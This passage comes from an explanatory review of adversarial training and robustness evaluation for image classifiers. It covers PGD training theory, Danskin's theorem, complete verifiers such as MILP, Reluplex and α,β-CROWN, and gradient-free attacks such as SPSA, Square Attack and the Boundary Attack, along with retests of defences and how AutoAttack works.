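They also tried other first-order attacks. PGD on a loss taken from Carlini and Wagner was slightly weaker than ordinary PGD. On CIFAR-10 it left 46.8% accuracy after 30 steps, one point more than ordinary PGD left after 20. On MNIST it left 94.0% after 40 steps, while ordinary PGD left 93.2% after the same number. A targeted attack, which pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class, was slightly stronger than ordinary PGD and left 92.7% on MNIST, also after 40 steps. These results fit the conjecture, but all the attacks used the gradient to increase the loss in much the same way, so they could all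 miss the same adversarial examples.

The MNIST results also show that a single run can be unreliable even when the loss peaks have similar heights. For about 4% of images, one 40-step run failed but the attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts succeeded. When an image is close to being misclassified, a small difference in loss determines whether the attack works.

Network size also mattered. The smallest MNIST networks could learn to classify ordinary images, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. Mądry and colleagues explain that a robust classifier has to separate the balls of allowed perturbations around the images, which can require a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves.

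The MNIST network got some of its robustness from thresholding pixels, which may not carry over to other images. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, then made each filter set all pixels below some brightness to zero. If the threshold is 0.5 and ε is 0.3, no allowed change to a pixel darker than 0.2 has any effect. This works well for digits, which are mostly pure black and white, but less well for photographs with many intermediate shades. Mądry and colleagues also tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled the resulting network on every test image.

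All these results are for an L∞ ball and may not hold in another norm. Mądry and colleagues chose this ball as a stand-in for visual similarity and called for future work on "more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity".

### What has been proved about PGD training

Experiments alone cannot show that PGD will keep finding high local maxima of the loss. Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* that, in a simplified setting, PGD quickly reaches a point near a local maximum. With step size η, the number of steps is at most proportional to 1/η², and the distance from the maximum is at most proportional to √η. Halving the step size therefore quadruples the limit on the number of steps and lowers the limit on the distance by about 30%.

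The proof first shows that the gradient never vanishes inside the ball, so every step makes progress until the search reaches the boundary. It then shows that the boundary has no saddle points (places where the surface is level but rises in some directions), so the search can't get stuck at one. Deng and colleagues also found that local peaks have more similar heights when the input values are smaller, which may partly explain the clustering that Mądry and colleagues saw.

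The assumptions exclude most practical networks. The result assumes a two-layer network with a smooth activation function and a squared loss, and an attacker who takes unsigned gradient steps in a small L2 ball. The width must grow at least as fast as the number of input values to the power 2.5, which for a CIFAR-10 image is over 500 million neurons before any constant factor. The weights must also still be at their random starting values, so the result applies only to the very beginning of training, whereas catastrophic overfitting can appear after many epochs. The result also concerns a local maximum, which is good enough only if no other local maximum is higher.

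*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that adversarial training can bring the loss under the chosen attack to within a small margin of the best robust loss available near the initial weights. The proof covers deep ReLU networks and holds for any attack. It requires input vectors of length 1, weights that stay close to their starting values, and very wide layers. For ten layers and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives a width of about 10²³, ignoring constant factors.

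The theorem is general because it guarantees low loss only at the points that the training attack finds. Gao and colleagues define an attack broadly enough to include one that leaves the image unchanged, and for that attack the theorem describes ordinary training. The theorem would also hold for an FGSM-trained network that has no defense against PGD. Gao and colleagues note that a stronger training attack gives a stronger guarantee, so the theorem shows that the weight updates can achieve low loss against the training attack, but not whether PGD is a strong enough attack to train with.

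Gao and colleagues also proved that wide enough networks can fit the training data robustly, but the width their proof required could grow exponentially with the number of input values. In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) reduced the required width and running time from exponential to polynomial for ReLU networks under additional assumptions about the data.

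Gao and colleagues proved that the capacity needed to fit n arbitrary examples robustly grows at least in proportion to n times the number of input values, while capacity roughly proportional to n is enough for ordinary fitting. This result supports the finding that small networks struggle.

In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora proved that both the attack and the training converge for two-layer networks of any width. They had to assume that a linear boundary separates the classes, and they changed the loss that the attacker maximises. The usual training loss is an upper bound on the error, so an attacker can raise it without causing an error. They reflected the loss about the origin so that the attacker raises a lower bound instead.

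The reflection also helps when the model is confident. When the model classifies an image correctly by a margin of 5, the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) has a slope of only 0.007, while the reflected loss has a slope of 0.993. The larger slope matters for attacks that take unsigned steps, but it doesn't change the sign of the gradient.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, came closest to proving what Mądry and colleagues hoped for. They showed that training against a gradient attack as weak as the fast gradient method, a one-step relative of FGSM, can make a network robust to every perturbation of the same radius, including those the attack never finds. Ordinary training on the same kind of data, even an unlimited amount, produces a network with near-perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs but almost none under attack.

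In their account, ordinary training gives each neuron a useful feature plus a small "dense mixture" of many others. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0.01 on each of 10,000 others. If an ordinary input contains ten of those other features with random signs, they change the neuron's output by only about 0.03. Moving the input an L2 distance of 0.5 along the mixture changes the output by 0.5. Adversarial training removes the mixture and keeps most of the original feature, so training on a simple attack that finds the mixture can be enough to protect against all the perturbations that exploit it.

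Allen-Zhu and Li found signs of this process in real networks. In a deep image classifier, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from zero to over 42%, while most filters stayed close to the directions they had learned from ordinary images. Their proof assumes a two-layer ReLU network, inputs that combine a few hidden features from a large set, and labels that depend on a weighted sum of those features. Under these assumptions a single gradient step is enough, but in practice, one-step training on CIFAR-10 at ordinary radii can destroy all robustness to PGD.

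They also proved that, for their data, no training method could make certain simpler models robust at the same radius, including the neural tangent kernel, a linearised version of the network. Gao and colleagues' proof also relies on the network being nearly linear close to its initial weights. The two results are compatible because they concern different data. However, Allen-Zhu and Li attribute robustness to changes in the network's features, and these changes are largely absent from the theory of very wide networks.

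### Danskin's theorem and the weight update

A perfect search would still leave the question of how to update the weights. The aim is to lower the worst-case loss

φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

but PGD training uses the gradient at a single perturbation and ignores the fact that the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, which dates from the 1960s, allows this under certain conditions, and *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) calls it the theoretical foundation of adversarial training.

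The theorem gives the rate at which φ changes when the weights move in a direction h:

φ′(θ; h) = max over δ* of h · ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and δ* ranges over all perturbations that tie for the highest loss. If there is only one, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at that perturbation, and moving against it lowers the worst-case loss. If several tie, the worst-case loss changes at the same rate as the loss that rises fastest or, if they all fall, the one that falls slowest.

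Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger corollary, that moving the weights against the gradient at any one of the tied perturbations lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. They showed that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient, and inferred that it must fall when the weights move the other way. This inference is valid where the worst-case loss is smooth but can fail at a kink, where the loss may rise in both directions.

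Cevher's lecture gives the simplest counterexample to the corollary. Suppose the model has one weight w and the loss is wδ, with δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is then |w|. At w = 0 every δ gives the same loss, and choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1 with respect to w. The corollary implies that lowering w will reduce the worst-case loss, but any move away from zero raises |w|. This does no harm to training here because w = 0 is already the best weight.

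Latorre et al. showed that a smaller learning rate does not prevent this kind of failure. The failure is more serious when a better direction exists but the single gradient misses it. Suppose a model has two weights, and two tied perturbations have weight gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 1). The table shows what happens when the weights move against different vectors, each multiplied by a step size s.

| The weights move against | First loss | Second loss | Worst-case loss |
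|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the first gradient | −s | +2s | +2s |
| (−2, 1), the second gradient | +2s | −5s | +2s |
| (−0.5, 0.5), the average | +0.5s | −1.5s | +0.5s |
| (0.1, 0.3) | −0.1s | −0.1s | −0.1s |

Training on either of the two perturbations PGD might return raises the worst-case loss by twice the step size. Averaging the two gradients doesn't solve the problem either, but a step against the vector (0.1, 0.3) lowers both losses.

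Near-ties cause much the same trouble as exact ties, which may be rare in practice. If the first loss in the example exceeds the second by 0.01, its gradient is the correct one by Danskin's theorem. But following it lowers the worst-case loss only if s is below 0.005, because above that value the second loss rises past the original maximum.

The evidence in favour of PGD suggests that local maxima of the loss often have nearly equal values. Mądry and colleagues found many distant perturbations with similar losses, and Cevher shows the same pattern in slides for a seminar at the University of Warwick. This similarity makes the search easier, since any of the maxima will do, but it also makes it less safe to update the weights using only one.

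Danskin's theorem also requires a loss that changes smoothly with the weights and a search that finds the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on one of the kinks that ReLU creates. For an imperfect search, they apply the theorem to a smaller region in which the perturbation found is the worst. The update then lowers the worst loss in that region, provided no other perturbation there ties for worst, but the loss elsewhere in the ball may rise. A poor search can even stop training altogether. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that a clearly suboptimal perturbation can have a zero weight gradient when the true worst case does not.

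### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre et al. propose a repaired update, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses several perturbations of each image. DDi computes a gradient for the model's weights from each set of perturbations, then takes a weighted average of these gradients. The averaging coefficients are non-negative, add up to 1 and make the average as short a vector as possible, according to an appendix of *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024). DDi then moves the model's weights in the direction opposite to this average.

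Weighting the gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 1) by 1 − t and t gives the vector (1 − 3t, t). Its squared length, (1 − 3t)² + t², is smallest at t = 0.3, which gives 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−2, 1) = (0.1, 0.3), the vector in the last row of the table. If the shortest vector is not zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers the loss at every perturbation used to compute it. If it is zero, no direction lowers the loss at all of them at once, at least to first order.

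This guarantee covers only the perturbations that the program has found, so DDi still depends on the search. With ten perturbations per image, DDi also takes roughly ten times the computation of ordinary PGD training, because each update needs ten searches and ten weight gradients.

On CIFAR-10, Latorre et al. found that robustness rose faster with DDi than with PGD early in training, and that training was more stable. The networks had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using the current batch's mean and spread. On networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, PGD training performed better, and Latorre et al. acknowledge that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher, one of DDi's inventors, told his students that the lack of a guaranteed descent direction "does not seem to matter" in practice.

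One possible reason is that successive updates correct one another. Suppose the program in the two-weight example always trains on whichever perturbation has the higher loss, beginning with the first. The first step raises the worst-case loss by 2s. But over ten steps, the program uses the first perturbation seven times and the second three times, and both losses fall by s overall. Ten DDi steps of the same scale, against (0.1, 0.3), would give exactly the same result. PGD training can therefore reach the right mixture over time, even though many of its individual steps go in the wrong direction.

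In this example the losses are linear in the weights. More generally, when the losses are convex in the weights, the gradient at any worst perturbation is a subgradient of the worst-case loss, and subgradient methods converge if the steps shrink suitably. Neural network losses are not convex in the weights, so this guarantee does not apply to them. The argument also does not explain why DDi did better on smooth networks and worse on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation.

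*Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports that weight gradients are larger and more variable in adversarial training than in ordinary training, which hinders the usual update rule, stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The paper proposes an alternative, ENGM, which regulates how much each image contributes to a batch's average gradient, and proves that ENGM's convergence rate does not depend on the variance of the gradients.

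## How close PGD comes to the true worst case

A gradient attack can miss adversarial examples without any indication that it has. For a small network, solvers known as complete verifiers can cover the whole perturbation set and either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists. Researchers have used these verifiers to measure how many adversarial examples gradient attacks miss.

### How a solver finds the exact answer

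Complete verifiers exploit the simple structure of ReLU networks. Each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, and everything else is a weighted sum. If it were known in advance which ReLUs output zero, the network would be linear and the problem would be easy.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe each ReLU with linear constraints and one binary variable, a. Let x be the neuron's input, y its output, and l and u the lower and upper limits of x over the perturbation set. If l is negative and u is positive, the constraints are

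y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ x − l·(1 − a),  a = 0 or 1

Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal x. The solver also requires that no pixel change by more than ε and that some wrong class score higher than the correct one. Any solution contains an adversarial example. If there is no solution, the network is robust on that image.

Many neurons don't need a binary variable. Suppose a neuron's input is 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ can vary from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3. The input then lies between 0.5 and 1.1, so the ReLU is always on. Only "unstable" neurons, whose input can be positive or negative, need a binary variable.

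With 100 unstable neurons, there are about 10³⁰ possible on-off patterns. The solver uses branch-and-bound to avoid trying them all. It first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program but allows some impossible outputs. With l = −2 and u = 3, for example, an input of 0 should give an output of 0, but the relaxed constraints allow anything up to 1.2. If even the relaxed problem has no solution, the image is robust. Otherwise the solver picks an unstable neuron, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and repeats the process for each.

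In the worst case, this can still take exponential time. Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that finding an adversarial example for a ReLU classifier is NP-complete. Running the network is enough to check a proposed example, but finding one can be hard because ReLUs can compute logical formulas. If p, q and r are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network built from such pieces can represent any instance of 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, so finding an adversarial example for that network means solving the instance.

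Trained networks are often much easier to verify than this worst case. The difficulty depends most on the number of unstable neurons, which depends on how the network was trained. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs. The PGD-trained one had an average of 546 unstable neurons per image and took 136 seconds to verify. The other, trained on provable bounds instead of attacks, had 121 and took 3.5 seconds.

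### The distance to the nearest adversarial example

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to determine whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance of an image. Reluplex is a complete verifier that extends the simplex method for linear programs to ReLUs. They started with an example from Carlini and Wagner's attack, then used binary search to find the smallest such distance to within 0.001.

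They tried to turn each of ten MNIST images into each of the nine other digits, which made 90 attempts per network. Both networks had about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden neurons. The table gives average L∞ distances for the attempts that Reluplex could finish.

| Training | Attempts finished | Distance found by the attack | Smallest distance | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
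| PGD | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |

In many attempts, the nearest adversarial example was 30–40% closer than the one the attack had found, a larger gap than the averages suggest. The attack was also a different gradient-based method from PGD.

Carlini and colleagues took the small average gap as support for Mądry and colleagues' claim that first-order attacks are "universal". The large individual gaps show that a network can resist a good gradient attack at a given radius and still have adversarial examples well within that radius. These gaps are consistent with the claim, which is only about gradient attacks.

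The same experiment gave the first proof that PGD training can produce real robustness. For the 35 attempts that Reluplex finished on both networks, PGD training raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Reluplex proved that no closer adversarial examples exist, so no future attack can undo this gain. The average gap between the distance the attack found and the true minimum was also about the same on both networks, so PGD training had not simply hidden adversarial examples from the gradient. However, 35 attempts on at most ten images is a small sample, and in seven of them PGD training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average.

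Marro and Lombardi made a similar comparison on over 2,200 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 18 networks with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. Two-thirds of the networks had some form of PGD training. For each image, they took the nearest adversarial example found by any of six attacks or by random noise. On average, this example was farther from the image than the true nearest one by 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. These gaps are smaller than the earlier 12%, probably because one attack could find a closer example when another did poorly, and because any wrong class counted as a success.

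The true gaps may be somewhat larger. Marro and Lombardi left out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases for which the solver did not find the exact distance, and attacks may do worse on these. The networks were also weak. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks classified only 45–51% of unaltered images correctly.

### How many errors PGD misses at a fixed radius

Robustness tests usually fix a radius and count errors within it. Tjeng and colleagues did this for the full MNIST test set, using both PGD and their exact solver. The last column of the table gives the share of vulnerable images for which PGD found no adversarial example. An image is vulnerable if the network classifies it correctly when unaltered but an adversarial example exists within the radius.

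| Training | ε | Error on unaltered images | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Provable bounds | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Provable bounds | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Provable bounds | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Provable bounds | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

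Only the network in the first row was trained with PGD. The others were trained on provable bounds, so their results show how well PGD searches but not how robust PGD-trained networks are at larger radii.

At ε = 0.1, PGD missed about the same share of vulnerable images on both kinds of network, so there is no sign that PGD training made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find. The comparison is rough, since the architectures differ and the PGD-trained network was trained at a larger radius, 0.15. For a second PGD-trained network, PGD found an error of 4.10%. The solver raised this to 4.21% but ran out of time on another 3% of images, so the exact error could be as high as 7.21%.

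### Why PGD misses examples near the edge of the ball

Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original image. Its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε.

They explain this with basins of attraction. An adversarial example's basin is the set of starting points from which PGD reaches it, so the chance that one random start succeeds is the share of the ball that these basins fill. When the nearest adversarial example is near the edge of the ball, usually only a small part of the ball is adversarial, and the basins tend to be small too. Suppose ε = 0.1 and an attacker must raise two particular pixels by at least 0.05 each. One in 16 random starting points already meets this condition. If both pixels must rise by at least 0.09, only one in 400 does.

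The distance measurements fit this pattern. If an attack always finds adversarial examples 12% farther away than the nearest one, it fails at radius ε only when the nearest one lies between about 0.89ε and ε. Such an attack looks nearly optimal in the distance tests, but how much it overestimates robustness in a fixed-radius test depends on how many images have their nearest adversarial example in that range.

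Tjeng and colleagues point out that a developer could exploit PGD's tendency to miss adversarial examples just inside ε by training a network to have as many of them there as possible. The network would appear robust to PGD without being robust. Distance only partly explains PGD's failures, because even for adversarial examples at the same distance, PGD did worse on networks trained for larger radii.

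More random starts help little when the basins are small. Carlini and colleagues saw this in their worst cases, where the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example. Gradient descent could find the example after a small step towards it, but random steps made little difference, as one would expect in high dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/28 with any particular direction. A random step therefore makes almost no progress towards the example, and half the time it moves slightly away.

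### What verifiers can settle in 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal since these experiments. The leading one, α,β-CROWN, came first among seven tools in a 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It first runs an attack, then tries a quick proof, and uses branch-and-bound only if both fail.

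For the quick proof, α,β-CROWN replaces each unstable ReLU with one straight line above it and one below, then works backwards through the network to find a linear function of the input that never exceeds the correct class's lead over a rival. The lowest value of this function in an L∞ ball is its value at the original image minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is the same calculation that makes FGSM exact for linear models. If this lowest value is positive for every rival, the image is robust. The method runs on graphics processors, and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied it to networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters.

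Verifiers still leave many images undecided on large networks. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) reports results for a recent version of α,β-CROWN, and *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports L2 results for a new method. In the table, the upper bound is the share of images without a known adversarial example. The last three rows are competition benchmarks, whose designers choose the images and radii.

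| Network | Perturbation | Proved robust | Upper bound | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, adversarially trained | L∞, 0.3 | 76.0% | 76.5% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small, adversarially trained | L∞, 2/255 | 48.5% | 50.0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, larger, adversarially trained | L∞, 2/255 | 51.5% | 65.0% | 13.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small, adversarially trained | L2, 32/255 | 49.0% | 63.5% | 14.5% |
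| Tiny-ImageNet | set by benchmark | 72.0% | 78.5% | 6.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | set by benchmark | 65.5% | 84.0% | 18.5% |
| Vision transformer, 76,000 parameters | set by benchmark | 61.0% | 100.0% | 39.0% |

For the MNIST network, *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) reports that two versions of its method proved robustness for the full 76.5%. This closed the remaining gap and showed that the upper bound was exact for an adversarially trained network at ε = 0.3. At the same radius, PGD missed 21% of vulnerable images on Tjeng and colleagues' bound-trained network. How much an attack misses therefore varies between networks, and it probably also depends on how thorough the attack is.

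An image may be undecided only because the verifier's bounds are too loose. On the CIFAR-10 network in the L2 row, none of the older methods that Chiu and colleagues tested could prove more than 13.5% of images robust, so at least 50% were undecided. The new method proved 49% robust, so most of the undecided images were in fact robust. The older methods did badly because they enclosed the possible neuron inputs in a box. The corners of a box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times as far when n is 3,072.

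Tjeng and colleagues found something similar when they set most of the smallest weights in an MNIST network to zero. The share of undecided images fell from 16.5% to 3.2%, while the proven error rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The remaining undecided images may still be more likely than the others to have adversarial examples, because images with a wide safety margin are usually the easiest to verify.

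Better bounds have helped more than better choices of which neuron to split. Davis and colleagues improved those choices by simulating two levels of splits in advance. This cut α,β-CROWN's average solving time by roughly 15–24%, but settled only two more images across six benchmarks.

Verification also gets harder as the radius grows, because more neurons become unstable. Most of the L∞ results above for CIFAR-10 use a radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual benchmark radius of 8/255. Even at small radii, ordinary PGD training can produce networks that are too hard for current verifiers. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) used PGD to train five networks, each with seven layers, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the PGD-trained network was 72.41% accurate under AutoAttack. They then ran α,β-CROWN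 on the first ten images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it could not prove robustness for any image. A network with the same architecture, trained partly on provable bounds, was 68.39% accurate under AutoAttack and had a certified accuracy of 65.08%. For the PGD-trained networks, the only practical way to check an attack's result is to run a stronger or different attack.

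## Searching without gradients and testing with mixed attacks

The most useful check on a PGD result is an attack that doesn't fail for the same reasons as PGD. Gradient-free attacks use only the model's outputs, either a score for each class or just the predicted label, so misleading gradients don't affect them.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind built an attack from SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an optimisation method from 1992. SPSA estimates the gradient by comparing outputs at pairs of nearby points. Let f(x) be the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin is negative when the model is wrong. Each step of the attack works as follows:

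1. Draw n random vectors v₁, …, vₙ, in which every entry is +1 or −1.
2. For each vector, measure how the margin changes over a short distance h in both directions: gᵢ = vᵢ · [ f(x + h·vᵢ) − f(x − h·vᵢ) ] / (2h)
3. Average the gᵢ and move x a small distance against the average, which lowers the margin.
4. Project the result back into the perturbation set.

Suppose f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂, whose gradient is (2, −1). Along the vector (1, 1), the slope is 1, so the estimate is (1, 1). Along (1, −1), the slope is 3, so the estimate is (3, −3). Their average is (2, −1), the exact gradient. An image has thousands of values, so the estimate is much noisier and the attack needs many vectors. Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 per step for up to 100 steps. An attack that runs all 100 steps on an image needs about 1.6 million evaluations of the model, although many attacks succeeded in fewer than ten steps.

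Because SPSA measures changes over a finite distance, it can work where the true gradient is useless. For example, suppose a defence rounds each input value to one decimal place. The output is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. At x = 0.32 with h = 0.1, SPSA compares the outputs at 0.42 and 0.22, which round to 0.4 and 0.2. The estimated slope is (0.4 − 0.2)/0.2 = 1, the same as the model would have without rounding.

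### Random search with squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped the gradient estimate altogether. In an L∞ ball, their attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set the shift of each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε at random.
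3. Keep the change if it lowers the margin, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the model is wrong or the query limit is reached.

On a 224 by 224 image with a limit of 10,000 queries, the squares shrink from 50 pixels wide to 3. The attack keeps the perturbation at a corner of the L∞ ball, except where pixel values are clipped at pure black or white, because successful L∞ perturbations usually lie at corners.

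The squares make the search much faster. On an undefended ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 339 when the same number of altered pixels were scattered across the image. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that convolutional filters combine neighbouring pixels, so a compact patch can change a filter's output more. They also proved that a simplified version of the search converges to a point where the gradient is zero, which is not necessarily the worst point in the ball.

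Square Attack exposes cases where PGD gets stuck at poor local peaks. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing are defences that restrict a network's raw class scores, called logits. Earlier work had broken them, but only by restarting PGD up to 10,000 times. The table shows robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. PGD had 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, while Square Attack ran once with up to 20,000 queries.

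| Defence | PGD, one start | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Clean logit pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

These gradients were of some use, since PGD eventually succeeded from some starting points. But a researcher who ran PGD only once would have overestimated the MNIST defences by more than 55 points.

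### Following the decision boundary from labels alone

A developer can also make the scores uninformative. Uesato and colleagues note that replacing the softmax with a hard maximum makes any model non-differentiable without removing any adversarial examples. The model then outputs only a label, which small changes to the input usually don't change, so SPSA and Square Attack get little information to guide their search.

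*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack for this setting. The attack starts from an input that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves towards the original image while keeping the wrong label. Each round takes a random sideways step at roughly the same distance from the original, then a small step towards it. The attack keeps the new point if it is still misclassified, and otherwise discards it and tries another. It adjusts its step sizes as it goes.

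Suppose the original image is at (0, 0) and the model is wrong wherever x₁ is at least 1. An attacker who starts at (3, 4), a distance of 5, can move straight towards the original as far as (1, 1.33), a distance of 1.67. A sideways step to (1.33, 1) keeps that distance and lets the attacker move towards the original again, to (1, 0.75), a distance of 1.25. Repeating these steps brings the attacker close to (1, 0), the nearest adversarial example. On standard image tasks, the Boundary Attack found perturbations about as small as those from gradient attacks.

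Each label provides little information, so later attacks are designed to use fewer queries. One approach searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest. Binary search takes about ten queries to locate the boundary along one direction to within a thousandth of the search range. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of these queries by testing two directions at the same distance. If only one of them fools the model, the boundary is closer in that direction, and the attacker doesn't need to locate it exactly in either.

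### Defences that had only looked robust

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA and stronger gradient attacks to retest several defences that process the image before classifying it. They limited perturbations to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Defence | Data | Original type of attack | Stronger attack | Method of the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
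| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Denoising network | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | PGD on denoiser and classifier together |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | 1% | Gradient steps over many random choices |

Only the first two results needed a gradient-free attack. The denoising network was fully differentiable, but its developers had tested it with perturbations computed on the undefended classifier. The network had won a competition against more than 100 attacks that did not take it into account.

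Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted that year. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the defence's design. They broke six completely and one partially, mostly by repairing the gradient:

- **Shattered gradients** come from steps such as rounding that have no useful derivative. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a smooth function when computing the gradient. If the defence only cleans up the image slightly, the substitute can simply be a function that returns its input unchanged.
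- **Stochastic gradients** come from random changes to the image or network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long chains of computation. The attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of other variables to avoid the chain, or use a substitute function as above.

Random resizing and padding fell from 32.8% accuracy to zero at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). PixelDefend fell from 46% to 9%. Uesato and colleagues reduced it to nearly the same accuracy, 10%, with SPSA, a very different method, although they tested only 100 images.

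Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under direct attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. They explain that the network was trained against a weak attack and could not withstand a stronger one. The developers' own results included a warning sign, since perturbations transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67%, more than the direct attack did.

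Athalye and colleagues list other signs of masking. One-step attacks may beat multi-step attacks, random sampling may find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, or a much larger ε may fail to increase the attack's success. An attack with no limit on ε should always succeed, so one that doesn't is faulty.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. PGD training kept its 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. The other method, which trains partly on perturbations from an earlier network, kept about 15% accuracy at half that radius.

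### How AutoAttack works

Athalye and colleagues had to design attacks for each defence, which takes time and skill. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack so that researchers could test a new defence without tuning anything. It counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail:

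- **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It runs for 100 steps.
- **Targeted APGD** uses a different loss and pushes the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn, for 100 steps each.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. It repeatedly approximates the boundary between the correct class and one of nine others as flat.
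- **Square Attack** gets 5,000 queries and is the only one that doesn't use a gradient.

PGD can fail because its step size is fixed. On the curved loss δ − 2δ² from earlier, steps of 0.1 ended up alternating between 0.2 and 0.3 without reaching the peak at 0.25. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, which lets it explore the whole ball, and checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of its 100 steps. It halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. In the example, halving the step to 0.05 would reach the peak from either 0.2 or 0.3.

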